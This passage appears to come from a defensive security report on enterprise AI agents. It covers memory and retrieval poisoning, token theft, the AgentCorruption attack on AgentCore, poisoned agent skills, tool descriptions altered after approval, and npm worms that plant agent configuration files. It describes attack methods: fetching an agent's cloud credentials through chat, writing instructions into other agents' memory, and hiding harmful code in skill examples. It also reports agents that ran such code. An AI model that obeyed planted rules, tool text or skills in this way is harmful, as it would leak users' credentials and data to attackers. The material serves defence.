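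A model that recognises an attack may still leave the poisoned text in place. In tests by Gadgil and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.7 always refused to follow a planted rule that would have exposed a private key, but in all ten trials the rule was still in the file after three sessions in sequence. GPT-5.2 followed the rule in three of its ten first sessions, but had removed it by the end of every sequence. Opus was cautious about editing the user's files, which is reasonable for an agent, and in a similar case it asked the user whether to delete the text. If nobody answers, the text stays in the file, and a weaker model may obey it in the next session.

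Deleting the original email or web page does not solve the problem either. *MemHarmBench* (2026) notes that an agent may keep an outsider's instruction as a rule or preference and continue to apply it. Poisoned data can also spread within memory. *MemoryDojo* (2026) explains that each session reads what earlier sessions saved and can add to it, so the effects can accumulate. For example, if an agent reads a false delivery address and then summarizes the order, the summary contains the false address too.

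### Why filters miss false facts

A filter can look for instructions in poisoned data, such as an order to forward invoices, but it has no command to find when the data contains only false facts, like the false helpdesk number. A planted record with the wrong account number for a supplier looks exactly like the true record. Examining the text can't reveal the error, because whether the number is right depends on the supplier's actual bank account.

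Zou and colleagues contrasted their false passages with prompt injection. Earlier studies had detected injected instructions with few errors, but the false passages contained no instructions to detect. They also tried filtering out text to which a language model assigns low probability. This was not enough to stop the attack, because fluent false text can be as probable as fluent true text.

Models also accept false facts more readily than suspicious requests. In the study by Xie and colleagues, attacks that planted false facts succeeded 74% of the time, compared with 36% for attacks that tried to change what the agent did and 7% for those that tried to change its preferences. The false facts worked on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, one of the newer models, in at least 96% of cases in each of the three business areas tested.

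The low figure for preferences may not hold elsewhere. Gadgil and colleagues placed a rule promoting a credit card directly in a behaviour file, and GPT-5.5 recommended the card in all ten single-session trials. Both Claude models almost always ignored the rule. The other study used different models and required the agent to save the text itself, so neither study gives a general rate for planted preferences.

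Memory files are also hard to filter because they are supposed to contain instructions. A user may want the agent to install a certain version of a package or write in a formal style, so a filter that removed every instruction would make the file useless. Claude Opus 4.7 installed the flawed package in nine of ten single-session trials, apparently because the planted requirement looked like ordinary project set-up. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found that existing defences against prompt injection only partly cover memory poisoning. Defenders therefore have to check a text's source as well as its wording.

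### Checks on writers, origins, changes and age

As a first check, the company lists everyone who can add or change text, directly or indirectly, in each source on the map of authority. For the customer database, this includes customers who fill in a form that creates a record there. For the fine-tuning data, it includes contractors who label examples. The list also includes the agent for any source where it saves its own notes.

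The inventory needs to cover more than what the product calls memory. *Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates* (2026) also lists files, scheduled tasks and skills, which are reusable instructions an agent can write for itself. Skills from outside suppliers raise separate software supply-chain questions.

The inventory often suggests a simple change. For example, if a payments agent looks up bank details in a ticket store that customers and translators can write to, the company can move those details to a store that only two people in finance can edit. The agent can still read the tickets, but the software should block it from taking account numbers from them.

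Provenance labels make such a rule possible by recording who wrote a text, how it arrived and when. When an agent summarises a text, the summary must keep the label. Otherwise, a memory drawn from a stranger's email would look like the agent's own knowledge.

Software outside the model should enforce the labels. A model may read a label and still fail to act on it, for the same reason that it cannot reliably separate instructions from data. The software can withhold outside text from certain tasks or refuse a payment whose account number came from an unapproved source. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes controls at several points, including provenance checks on stored documents and filters on search results.

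Labels also help an investigator trace a strange payment back to the email that caused it, if the log records which entries the agent had read before each action. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a detector that examines one exchange at a time cannot see both the planting of a memory and its later use. But a label identifies only an account, so an attacker who edits a trusted record from a stolen staff account gets a trusted label.

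Reviewing changes covers part of that gap. The company keeps earlier versions of important documents and memory files, and a second person approves each change before the agent can read it. For instruction files that load in every session, the reviewer asks who wanted the new rule. A false account number looks like any other, so the reviewer checks facts such as bank details against a source the editor could not have altered, for instance by calling the supplier on a number from the signed contract.

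Reviewing every document this way would cost too much, so companies need to start with pages that can cause a payment, a change of access or a legal commitment. The reviewer should also receive any warning the agent gives about its own files, because the agent may flag a hostile rule without removing it.

The last check is an expiry date on memory. An agent that fixes a calendar clash does not need to remember the email about it six months later. Microsoft advises users to review their assistant's saved memories, delete any they do not recognise and clear the memory from time to time. That works for one person with one assistant, but Zhang and colleagues assume that users do not routinely inspect memory, and some systems keep it in databases that are hard for people to read. A company with many agents needs software that deletes entries when they expire unless someone renews them.

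An agent becomes less useful when its memories expire. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* found that saving and retrieving memories aggressively improves performance on long tasks but also gives attackers more openings. One compromise is to set a long expiry period for memories the agent's own user has confirmed and a period of only a few days for those drawn from outside content. A summary should expire as soon as any of its sources does, because otherwise the agent can renew a false entry by rewriting it.

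## Checking identities: stolen accounts, tokens and delegated access

A provenance label is only as reliable as the account it names, so checks on text depend on checks on identities. Identity checks also depend on text checks, because text can make an agent reveal its own credentials.

An intruder with a staff login can send the company assistant requests that look legitimate because they come from a valid account. The intruder can also edit a source that more powerful agents trust, such as the translation agency's tickets.

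Manipulation can also come before the theft, as in the Antigravity case, where a planted web page led the model to collect credentials. Once the attacker has the credentials, they can use them without going through the model, so neither a model refusal nor a prompt filter can block the next request.

### Why a stolen token passes multi-factor authentication

Multi-factor authentication asks a person for a second proof of identity at sign-in, such as a code from a phone. An access token comes into use after that. When a company connects an AI product to its mail, the exchange usually goes like this:

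1. An employee signs in to the login service with a password and a second factor.
2. The login service lists the permissions that the product wants, and the employee approves them.
3. The login service gives the product an access token. It often adds a refresh token, which the product can exchange for a new access token when the old one expires.
4. The product sends the access token with each request, and the mail server checks that the token is valid and covers the request.

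The employee takes part only in steps 1 and 2. The product has to keep working while the employee is asleep or on holiday, so the mail server does not ask anyone for a code at step 4. An intruder who copies the token also starts at step 4 and sends the same string that the product would have sent. The server accepts the string unless it also checks something the intruder could not copy, such as a key that never leaves the product's machine.

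A thief who has only the access token can use it only until it expires, so a short lifetime, such as an hour, limits the damage. A thief who also takes the refresh token, and whatever secret the product uses to redeem it, can keep obtaining new access tokens until someone revokes the grant. Changing the employee's password does not always revoke it. On many services an administrator has to do that separately, which requires knowing that the grant exists.

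### Agents that inherit a user's full rights

Some agents need no access grant of their own because they use sessions the user has already opened. *Your Coding Agent Found Your AWS Credentials* (Smith, 2026) describes an engineer who used an AI agent for design work. To get information about the company's Amazon Web Services (AWS) set-up, the agent used the AWS session that the engineer had already opened from the command line. The anecdote promotes a product from the identity firm HYPR, but a program that a user starts can normally use the sign-ins the user has left open on the machine.

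Nobody attacked this engineer, and the agent was trying to finish its task, but an injected instruction could have used the same access. Suppose another engineer, who administers 40 databases, asks an agent why one of them is slow, and the agent reads an error log that contains planted text. If the agent has the engineer's rights, the text could lead it to delete any of the 40. If it has a separate identity that can only read the slow database, the worst outcome is a leak of that database's contents. The separate identity also gives the agent its own name in the audit log, so an investigator can tell its actions from the engineer's.

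Separate identities cause a different problem if the company makes them too broad. An HR agent with its own access to every personnel file might tell an intern a colleague's salary, although the intern could never have opened the file. This is the confused deputy again. Running the agent with the intern's rights would prevent it, but when the HR director uses the same agent, those inherited rights cover everything the director can open. A safer rule is to take the overlap:

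effective permissions = what the user may do ∩ what the task needs

The symbol ∩ means that a permission counts only if it is in both sets. The intern's request cannot reach the salary file because the intern has no right to open it. The director's question about holiday entitlement cannot reach it either, because answering the question does not require the file. Software outside the model must apply the rule, since planted text can change the model's assessment of what the task needs.

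Even a narrow overlap in permissions can give an agent broad access if the systems it covers lead to others. The Hacker News' *AI Agents Are Rewriting the Rules of Lateral Movement* (2026) warns that agents can chain credentials and tools to gain access beyond their direct permissions. For instance, an agent allowed to read a shared folder can also use any password saved there.

### AgentCorruption: one message to a public agent

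Researchers at the security firm Zenity combined a manipulated agent, stolen credentials and a role with overly broad permissions to attack Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, Amazon's platform for running AI agents. They published the attack, which they named AgentCorruption, on 8 October 2026 alongside a talk at the SecTor conference in Toronto, according to Spcnet.it's *AgentCorruption* (2026). The attacker needed only chat access to one publicly reachable agent.

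AgentCore runs each agent in its own small virtual machine, which separates it from other customers' software and from other agents. Inside the machine, a metadata service supplies temporary credentials for the agent's execution role, the set of permissions under which the agent works. Cloud platforms do this so that developers do not have to store permanent keys in their code. But the service answers requests from inside the machine without checking their purpose.

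*AgentCorruption* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes how researchers built a simple agent with a standard tool for making web requests. In the chat, they asked it to fetch its own credentials and send them to a server they controlled. It did, as did an agent with a tool for running commands. Zenity blamed the platform instead of the tools, arguing that "anything that can generate outbound traffic" could reach the metadata service.

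The credentials also worked outside Amazon's platform, so the researchers could continue from their own computer. Their access depended on the execution role. The role AgentCore attached by default covered AgentCore resources throughout the region (the group of data centres where the agent ran).

| What the default role allowed | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|
| Listing the logs | The names of all agents in the region and the identifiers of their memory stores |
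| Downloading software images | Other agents' source code and anything else packaged with it |
| Calling other agents | Access to internal agents that the public should never reach |
| Listing and reading sessions | Private conversations between other agents and their users |
| Adding and deleting session records | Control over conversation history and long-term memory |
| Fetching stored secrets | Keys for outside services connected to the agents |

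The researchers then used the access to add instructions to other agents' long-term memory, directing each agent to consult a web address they controlled before every answer and follow the instructions there. The stolen credentials expired within hours, but a poisoned memory entry lasts until someone removes it. An employee would keep using what looked like the usual company agent while an outsider changed its instructions.

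AgentCorruption therefore meets the definition of a combined attack twice. The chat message gave the attacker credentials, which then gave permission to write to other agents' memories. In the terms of the promptware kill chain, the last step achieved persistence and command and control, but the attacker reached it through the cloud's permission system, which the kill chain does not describe.

The researchers attacked a simple agent of their own, so the demonstration does not show how often a company's well-defended public agent would carry out the request. The later steps do not depend on the model, because anyone with the credentials could have used the role in the same way, however they obtained them.

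Zenity (2026), which sells security software for AI agents, including those on AgentCore, headlines its research with the claim that one prompt could take over all AgentCore agents in an account and region. This is true only if the first agent has the broad role. Cornelißen notes that a narrow role made for one agent would have limited the damage to that agent.

The risk here comes from the first agent's role. A company could carefully limit its payroll agent's role and still leave that agent exposed, because the attacker would call it with permissions taken from a forgotten test agent. A review that starts with the most sensitive agents can miss this. On a map of authority, the test agent would have an arrow to every other agent in the region.

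### Amazon's fixes and its objection

Zenity told Amazon about the access to credentials on 25 December 2025 and about the over-broad role on 12 January 2026. Amazon dealt with the credentials first. From 14 February, AgentCore used only a stricter version of the metadata service, which requires software to obtain a session token before requesting credentials. This stops a tool that can make only the simplest kind of web request, but an agent that can run commands may still be able to complete both steps and steal the credentials.

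Amazon took longer to narrow the role's permissions. It told Zenity on 25 February that it was working on the cause, and on 12 April it closed the first report as "informative". Zenity found the permissions unchanged on 22 June. By 29 September, the role no longer let an agent call other agents, read private conversations or fetch secrets from Amazon's secrets store, and Amazon had narrowed other permissions too. Zenity does not know exactly when the change came between those two checks, but it was more than five months after Zenity reported the role.

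Amazon does not regard any of this as a vulnerability. According to Cornelißen, a spokesperson told two news outlets that the research showed "expected and documented behavior". That position has some merit, because handing credentials to software inside a virtual machine is normal in cloud computing, the role did what its written policy allowed, and customers could replace it with their own.

But customers could replace the role only if they knew they needed to. Unit 42, the research team of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, had already warned Amazon about such roles on 17 November 2025, when it reported a closely related weakness in the AgentCore starter toolkit. This program sets up an agent together with its memory store, software image and execution role. The role's permissions covered agents, memory stores and images across the whole account, which Unit 42 called "Agent God Mode".

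The permissions reinforced one another. An attacker needed the memory store's identifier to read another agent's memory, and that identifier was hard to guess. But the role also allowed the attacker to download the other agent's software image, and in Unit 42's test a file in that image contained the identifier. The attacker could then read or poison the conversation history. Zenity's researchers got the same identifiers from the logs, so hiding them in one place would not have been enough.

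Unit 42 also found a route that Cornelißen's account of AgentCorruption does not include. Agents on AgentCore can pass code to a code interpreter, a separate service that runs it under its own role. An agent's default role let it use any interpreter in the account. An agent with few rights could therefore look for an interpreter with more rights and use it to do things the agent could not do directly.

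Unit 42 began with an agent that an attacker had already compromised, and did not explain how that would happen. Zenity showed one way to do it, with a chat message. Together, the two investigations give a fairly complete picture of the attack. Mitigant's *AgentCore or AgentSore* has since described a repeatable test of the later steps, in which one agent has the toolkit's broad role and attacks a second agent in the same account by four paths. All three firms sell cloud or agent security, but any customer could inspect the permissions they worked from.

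Amazon told Unit 42 that the toolkit's automatic roles "should never be used in a production system" and added a warning to its documentation that the roles are for development and testing. Mitigant points out that a company that missed the warning may still have the broad role in production. It also passes on advice to replace the toolkit with a newer command-line program.

The disagreement over the word "vulnerability" matters in practice because many companies learn what to fix from published lists of vulnerabilities, and a documented default may never appear on them. A company that deployed agents before the autumn of 2026 should check which role each one has, rather than assume that Amazon's new default replaced the old one.

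An attacker can also get an agent's credentials without talking to the agent. The security firm BeyondTrust found that one permission in a customer's AWS account was enough to read the credentials of any AgentCore execution role, bypassing the agent, the model and its safeguards. *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Flaws Could Expose AWS Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) reports separate flaws in Amazon's development kit for AgentCore that could let attackers run commands and reach credentials. Taking a public chat agent offline would close the route that Zenity used, but it would not stop an intruder who has the right cloud permission. Giving the agent's role fewer permissions limits the loss in every case.

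SecureW2's *AWS Bedrock ‘Agent God Mode’* calls the fault an authorisation failure and notes that a draft internet standard already prescribes one identifier per agent. Amazon previewed per-agent identities in December 2026, according to KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* (2026).

### Salesloft Drift and Vercel: theft without a prompt

Two of the best-documented thefts through AI products did not require manipulating a model. Both depended on delegation. The victims had given a supplier's product lasting access to their systems.

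Drift, a chat product for sales teams owned by the software company Salesloft, answers visitors on a company's website and can pass their details to the company's customer records in Salesforce. To do this, it holds a token for each customer's Salesforce account. Salesloft's investigation found that an intruder had entered its code repository between March and June 2025, then reached Drift's cloud environment and took customers' tokens.

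Google's threat intelligence team reported that the intruder used the tokens from 8 to 18 August 2025 to export data from Salesforce accounts. More than 700 organisations may have been affected. The requests to Salesforce carried valid tokens from an application that the customers had approved. The intruder then searched the exported data for more credentials, including passwords and keys to cloud services. On 20 August Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's tokens, which ended access through those tokens but could not recover the data already taken. Google later found that the intruder had also stolen tokens for Drift's email connection and used some to read mail in a small number of Google Workspace accounts.

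Cloudflare, which provides security and network services to websites, was among the victims. It reported that the intruder took the text of customer support cases, where people often include log files, keys and other information they would never make public. Cloudflare searched the stolen text and found 104 of its own access tokens. It replaced them all and saw no sign that anyone had misused them. One over-trusted connection had exposed credentials that could be used to enter other systems.

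The Vercel case, disclosed in April 2026, began with the malware at Context.ai that CYFIRMA described. Vercel, which hosts websites and applications, said that the intruder used the compromised AI product to take over an employee's Google work account and then enter some of Vercel's environments. The intruder could read stored settings, such as database passwords, if customers had left them at the default instead of marking them as sensitive. Vercel stores sensitive values in a form that people cannot read back, and it had no evidence that the intruder had obtained those.

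Neither intruder needed to manipulate a model, so a filter for injected instructions, or a model that refused every injection, would not have stopped either theft. Two incidents cannot show how common each kind of attack is, and companies may find it easier to recognise a stolen token than a manipulated agent. But they do show that attackers can succeed through conventional theft alone, and at a scale that no publicly known prompt injection had matched by the time of the Drift theft. A company with little money for defence should find out which AI products hold access tokens for its systems before it buys a tool that inspects prompts.

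Token theft could also start a combined attack. A token that permits writing as well as reading would let an intruder plant a false record in the customer database for an agent to find later. The accounts of the Drift theft describe intruders exporting data, not planting false records. It is still worth removing write permission from any product that does not need it.

### An identity check, worked on one agent

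The cases above suggest asking who owns each agent, what its credentials permit, when they expire, and which systems someone could reach with them. The list of agents should come from the login service and the cloud account, which record the grants that exist. A list of approved AI products would miss products that employees connected without asking and test agents that everyone has forgotten.

The translation agency's intake agent is a good place to start because anyone can email it. Suppose the agency finds the following.

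| Question | What the agency finds | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Who answers for the agent and can switch it off? | A project manager who left in March. The agent still runs under that person's account. | The head of operations becomes the owner and names a deputy. The agent gets a non-human identity of its own. |
| What do its credentials permit? | Reading and sending mail from all 14 company mailboxes, editing any ticket and requesting refunds | Reading the one mailbox that clients write to, and opening new tickets |
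| When do they stop working? | Never, unless someone revokes them | Access tokens last an hour. The grant ends after 90 days unless the owner renews it. |
| Which systems could a thief or a manipulated agent reach? | Mail, tickets and the payment system, and any service that resets passwords by email | Client mail and new tickets, and through them the scheduling agent and the payment system |

The owner comes first because the other answers depend on someone who knows what the agent is for. Closing the former manager's account would stop the agent in the middle of the working day, which is often why such accounts stay open. If the agent has its own identity, the agency can close the account and keep the agent running.

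To set the scope, the agency compares what the credentials permit with what the agent has used. Three months of logs show that the agent opened one of 14 mailboxes and created tickets but never edited an old one. It requested six refunds, few enough for a person to handle. A rare task may not have come up in three months, and an attacker's activity would look like the agent's own, so the new owner checks each permission against the agent's job before keeping it.

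The time limit has to apply to every credential. If the agency shortened the access token's lifetime but left a permanent refresh token in a settings file, a thief would take the refresh token. The 90-day limit on the grant ends both, and the renewal gives the owner a reason to review the scope.

The last question is the hardest, because the answer includes systems that nobody connected to the agent. Many services let users reset a password through an emailed link. An agent that could read all 14 mailboxes could read those links, so someone who stole its token might get into the agency's accounts with its bank, web host and tax adviser if those services require only the link. Limiting the token to one mailbox removes this danger, provided no service sends reset links there. The agency checks, finds that its website account uses that mailbox, and moves the account to another address.

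After all these changes, an attacker can still reach the payment system by the longer route, through the tickets and the scheduling agent. Tighter credentials for the intake agent cannot close this route, because the agent's job is to open tickets.

To test the result, an agency administrator uses the agent's new token to try to open a second mailbox, edit an old ticket and request a refund. All three attempts should fail. The administrator also revokes the grant and measures how long the agent can still read mail. Some services accept an access token until it expires, even if the grant behind it has been revoked, so the agent may keep its access for up to an hour.

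## Checking what the system is built from: packages, tool servers and agent skills

Narrow permissions also limit what an agent's software dependencies can do, because a third-party package or tool often runs with the agent's permissions as soon as it loads.

### Five kinds of dependency

An enterprise AI system usually has five kinds of dependency.

| Dependency | Who publishes it | When it loads | What it can carry |
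|---|---|---|---|
| Model files | The model's maker, or anyone who uploads a modified copy to a sharing site | When the application starts | Learned behaviour, including backdoors; in some file formats, also code |
| Software packages | Companies and volunteers, through public registries | At installation, and again when a program imports them | Code, and documentation that an agent may read |
| Tool servers | Software firms, volunteers or the company's own staff | When an agent session starts, and at each tool call | Code, and descriptions and replies that the model reads |
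| Agent skills | On open marketplaces, almost anyone | When a task matches the skill's description | Instructions, often with code |
| Project configuration files | Anyone who can change the project's repository, its shared store of code | When someone opens the project or starts an agent in it | Commands, written instructions or both |

In a conventional supply-chain attack, a tampered dependency does harm only when a computer runs its code. An agent also reads documentation, tool descriptions and skills, so a dependency can do harm through its text alone. A scanner that searches for malicious code may miss English instructions that could lead an agent to write and run such code itself.

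Agent configuration files are especially exposed. Tenable's *Your AI agent’s config is now the payload* (2026) points out that developers trust them as settings, editors run their commands automatically, and models treat their text as authoritative instructions. It adds that many teams regard these files as personal preferences and rarely review them. Tenable sells security software, but a team can check this last claim by looking at who approved the most recent change to its own files.

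### The poisoned-skills study

Agent skills are instruction files, often with scripts, for tasks such as editing a presentation. Agents can write their own, but many skills come from open marketplaces. One of these, SkillsMP, listed more than 631,000 skills in March 2026 and required no security review, according to *Supply-Chain Poisoning Attacks Against LLM Coding Agent Skill Ecosystems* (Qu, Deng and colleagues, 2026).

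The researchers tested what happens after a coding agent loads a poisoned skill. Their simulated attacker could publish a skill but could not see the user's request, change the system prompt or break the agent's isolation. The harmful lines were in code examples and configuration templates, which agents tend to copy, rather than in direct orders to the agent. An agent doing a routine task could copy an example into its own code and run it.

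Security experts wrote 81 such skills by hand, and Claude Opus 4.6 expanded the set to 1,070. The full set covered 15 kinds of attack, including credential theft and hidden remote access. The researchers ran every skill on eight combinations of agent software and model, and recorded whether the agent wrote the harmful code and whether it also ran it.

| Agent software | Model | Wrote or ran the harmful code | Ran it | Test ended in an error |
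|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13.5% | 2.3% | 0.7% |
| Claude Code | GLM-4.7 | 16.8% | 2.4% | 1.3% |
| Claude Code | MiniMax-M2.5 | 20.5% | 13.3% | 1.5% |
| OpenHands | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.0% | 10.7% | 12.6% |
| OpenHands | GLM-4.7 | 33.5% | 27.1% | 10.1% |
| OpenHands | MiniMax-M2.5 | 27.0% | 25.5% | 64.5% |
| Codex | GPT-5.4 | 11.6% | 3.8% | 61.0% |
| Gemini CLI | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.0% | 4.2% | 6.5% |

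The percentages count errors, which were technical failures such as timeouts, as failed attacks. Excluding the tests with errors raises the share of skills that ran from 3.8% to about 10% for Codex and from 25.5% to about 72% for MiniMax on OpenHands. The low figure for Codex is therefore weak evidence that it resisted the attacks.

Poisoned examples were more effective than explicit instructions to run harmful code. With Claude Code and Sonnet, 25 of 1,070 poisoned skills succeeded, compared with none of 1,070 explicit instructions. That share is small, but an attacker can publish many skills and needs only one to work.

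Both the model and the software around it helped prevent harmful code from running. Claude Code reviews permissions and restricts which files an agent can reach, while OpenHands, an open-source agent, relied on the model to refuse. GLM-4.7 ran harmful code 11 times as often on OpenHands as on Claude Code, and Sonnet's rate rose from 2.3% to 10.7%. Qu and colleagues conclude that Claude Code's controls are almost redundant for a well-trained model, because only five skills that Sonnet refused on Claude Code ran on OpenHands. But most of the extra cases must have been skills for which Sonnet wrote the harmful code on Claude Code without running it, so the controls probably protected Sonnet too.

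Combining checks also reduced the number of skills that got through. On Claude Code, only 1.6% of the skills got past all three models, compared with 13% to 20% for each model separately. A scanner that inspected the skill files without running them flagged 90.7% of the set, and 27 skills got past both the scanner and a model's refusals. The researchers calculated these overlaps afterwards and did not test a working system with a second model as reviewer.

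The most successful skills looked like routine set-up work. Only one skill ran with all three models on Claude Code. It changed where Python's package installer looks for software, so every later installation could fetch the attacker's packages. Codex's sandbox, which confines the agent to a project folder, allowed similar changes because the settings files were in that folder.

The vendors confirmed four security problems that the researchers reported, and two deployed fixes. OpenHands added a warning to its system prompt that repository content is untrusted, and the agent then refused three attacks that had previously worked. Three cases are too few to show that the warning would stop an attacker who adapts to it. The study's percentages do not estimate how often a company will suffer such an attack, because the study assumed that the agent had already loaded the poisoned skill and companies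 have since moved to newer models.

### Tools that change after approval

A company can copy and inspect a skill as a file, but a tool server can send different text each time an agent connects. At the start of a session, the server sends the agent a name and description for each tool, which the model uses to decide when and how to call the tool. Many applications ask the user to approve a tool once and then remember the approval by the tool's name.

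Suppose the translation agency approved a calendar tool whose description said it finds free appointments. Months later, an intruder at the calendar firm adds a sentence to the description telling agents to include the full text of the ticket in every search. The application does not require approval for the new description because the tool's name is the same. The scheduling agent may then send clients' details to the calendar firm with each request.

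Approval of a tool should cover only the description that was reviewed, not any text the server later sends under the same name. The agency can enforce this by storing a hash of the approved description, a short fingerprint computed from the text. If even one word changes, the hash changes too, and the software can block the tool until someone has read the new version.

The hash covers only the description. A server that runs on the supplier's machines can change what the tool does with the data, or put an instruction in a reply, without changing the description. The agency still needs to limit what the scheduling agent can send and treat every reply as outside text.

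### Packages that models invent

Coding models sometimes recommend packages that do not exist. The names often sound plausible because they combine familiar words, and a model may suggest the same one to many users. An attacker who notices this can publish malware under that name on a public registry. Developers who later follow the model's advice may install the malware.

Attackers have long used a related trick called typosquatting, in which they register misspellings of popular packages. A careful developer can catch a misspelling by checking it against the correct name, but an invented name has no correct version to compare it with. The danger increases when an agent installs packages by itself, because nobody sees the error that would normally reveal a nonexistent name or questions a package with no history.

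The attacker exploited the model's mistake but did not manipulate the model, so this is not a combined attack. A conventional defence is for the company to run its own registry of approved packages and block agents from installing from anywhere else. A request for a package name the model invented then fails, even if an attacker has registered that name publicly.

### SANDWORM_MODE and its rogue tool server

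Several attacks in 2026 combined tampered packages with coding assistants. According to SecurityWeek, they built on Shai-Hulud, a worm that hit roughly 800 packages on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript, in September and November 2025. A package worm searches an infected computer for tokens that can be used to publish software, then adds itself to every package those tokens cover. When people install the new versions, the worm steals their tokens too.

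In February 2026, the security firm Socket disclosed SANDWORM_MODE, a worm in 19 npm packages, some of them disguised as AI coding tools. According to CrowdStrike's *Denying the Worm* (2026), the worm installed its own tool server in a hidden folder and registered it as trusted in the settings of several assistants, including Claude Desktop and the code editor Cursor. The server then sent the assistant instructions to collect login keys, cloud credentials and npm tokens without telling the user.

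This part of the attack needed both the malicious package, which installed the tool server, and the server's text, which got the assistant to search for secrets. But the worm also stole many of the same secrets directly, along with keys for nine AI providers, so an assistant that refused the instruction would not have prevented that theft. SC Media reports that Socket could not determine whether the worm came from Shai-Hulud's creators or a copycat.

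The worm was also hard to detect. CrowdStrike studied 14 of its behaviours and found only two that could support reliable alerts to customers, because coding assistants and automated release systems routinely do most of the same things. On developers' machines, the worm waited 48 to 96 hours before unpacking its main functions. By then, a company might no longer have the records linking the activity to the installation.

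### Miasma and its configuration files

On 1 June 2026, attackers put a worm called Miasma into 32 npm packages from the software company Red Hat. Microsoft (2026) traced the compromise to the automated pipeline that built and published the packages. Tenable reports that a dark-web monitoring firm had detected a Red Hat employee's GitHub credential and session cookie, though this does not establish how the attackers got in.

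Two days later, Miasma also began spreading through source code on GitHub. SafeDep's *Miasma Worm Targets AI Coding Agents via GitHub Repos* (2026) describes a change made to five repositories within 49 seconds. It added one malicious program and five ways to start it. Claude Code and Gemini CLI would run the program at the start of a session, the editor VS Code would run it when someone opened the folder, and the project's test command would also run it. For Cursor, the attacker wrote a project rule that told the AI agent to run the program.

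Of the five triggers, only the Cursor rule needed a model to follow an instruction. The other four used ordinary automation features, so a model that refused every prompt injection would not have blocked them.

An infected repository was safe to download but not to open. SafeDep's *Config Files That Run Code* notes that most of these tools first ask whether the user trusts the project, and that developers often agree without reading the question. Their approval then covers configuration files they may never have looked at.

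SafeDep found the same files in more than 120 repositories, including one of Microsoft's. SafeDep's *Miasma Worm* reports that a new search eight days after the attack found the malicious program still live in 123 repositories. Almost all of those that had removed it had a security team.

Microsoft's case shows why a stolen token must be replaced quickly. NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case* reports that attackers used the same contributor's account against the company's durabletask project on 19 May and again on 5 June. Either nobody had replaced the token in those 17 days, or the worm had stolen the new one.

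### ChainDrop and the search for AI credentials

In August 2026, a Shai-Hulud variant called ChainDrop spread much faster. *ChainDrop npm Worm* (Likhith, 2026) reports 444 poisoned packages and 2,212 malicious versions in under four hours. Microsoft found that the worm could also use stolen GitHub credentials to add Claude Code and VS Code configuration files to other repositories. It could then spread through a colleague's project to a developer who had never installed a poisoned package.

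In the sample that Unit 42 (2026) analysed, the VS Code trigger worked, but the Claude Code trigger started a program that looked for the main malware in a folder where the worm had never put it. This mistake protected Claude Code users, but a later version could correct it.

ChainDrop also searched the settings of AI tools for credentials, which can include keys for model providers and tokens for tool servers. The Hacker News' *Shai-Hulud's Reach Just Grew to 469 Credential Locations. Here's What That Means* (2026) reports that the security firm GitGuardian found a recent variant checking 469 locations, up from 189 in earlier variants.

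Tenable found that some variants also change the assistant's settings in the developer's home folder. The malware then starts with every project, including clean ones, and remains after the developer deletes the infected package. Recovery has to cover both the settings and the package. The order of the steps also matters, because some of these worms can delete the owner's files if someone revokes a stolen token.

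### What a valid signature proves

Some companies accept a package if it has a valid signature. On npm, a package can also have provenance, a signed record of the build system and source repository it came from. The Red Hat packages that contained Miasma had authentic provenance because the attackers published them through Red Hat's real release process.

SLSA (2026), a project that sets standards for secure software builds, describes how attackers published 84 malicious package files on 11 May 2026 under the name of TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries. They first proposed a code change, which an automated check ran with the project's own permissions. That code left poisoned files in a cache shared with the official release process. When the release process loaded them, the attackers' code took the process's identity token from memory and used it to sign and publish the packages.

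The resulting records correctly named TanStack's repository and build system, so a customer who checked for the expected builder would have accepted the packages. SLSA notes that a signed artifact is not necessarily trustworthy.

A valid signature proves that someone with access to the signing identity signed the file and that nobody has altered it since. Valid provenance also links the file to a particular repository and build system. This stops an impostor who registers a similar name but cannot use the real project's build system. Neither proves that the source code is safe, that the maintainers meant to publish it or that the build was free of intruders.

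The strength of the evidence also depends on the build system. SLSA places npm's built-in provenance at its Level 2, which requires a hosted build system and an authenticated record. Level 3 also requires isolation, so that one build cannot poison another's cache or access the signing key. According to SLSA, the build system for the TanStack packages did not meet Level 3, although several reports said the packages did. SLSA also says that a Level 3 build system would have prevented this attack. Even a Level 3 system will build a malicious package if the source code is malicious.

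Other evidence can reveal a compromised build. Both of TanStack's malicious releases came from runs that failed, so an alert for packages published by failed runs could have caught them within minutes. If a build is reproducible, an independent party can also rebuild the package from the same source and compare the results.

Signatures on skills and tool servers have the same limits. A signed skill may contain exactly what its publisher wrote and still lead the agent to do something harmful, so someone has to read it.

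### Checks before installing, opening or connecting

Pinning means recording the exact version of each dependency and installing only that version, ideally after checking its hash. ChainDrop published its infected packages as small updates, which many projects accept automatically. A pinned project would have stayed on the old version. But pinning also keeps known flaws in place, and it doesn't help when a developer chooses to update and the new version is infected.

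An installation delay covers part of that gap. Microsoft recommends a setting in npm's command-line program that rejects package versions below a minimum age. ChainDrop's first wave took less than four hours, so a one-week delay would probably have given others time to find and remove the infected versions before a company installed them. The delay should be longer than four days, because malware with a timer like SANDWORM_MODE's could still be dormant when a shorter delay ends. Urgent security fixes need an exception that a named person approves.

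A delay works only if someone else finds the problem in time, and it applies only to packages from a registry. It would not have protected a developer who opened one of the GitHub repositories that still carried Miasma after eight days.

Microsoft and Tenable both advise companies to block the scripts that packages run during installation. This would have stopped the usual first step of ChainDrop and of Miasma's Red Hat packages. It would not have stopped SANDWORM_MODE, which started when a program imported the package. In July 2026, Microsoft (2026) reported another import-time attack through packages for AsyncAPI, a standard for describing how programs exchange messages. Blocking scripts takes little effort, but companies should not assume a package is safe because nothing suspicious happened during installation.

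Companies also need to review instruction files the way they review code. These files include skills, agent rules, editor tasks and the settings that determine where packages come from. Tenable recommends requiring approval for changes to these files and checking their hashes before any AI-assisted task runs. Reviewers should ask what each new command starts and why the project needs it. The poisoned-skills study suggests taking particular care over new package sources, since every model tested on Claude Code treated those changes as routine.

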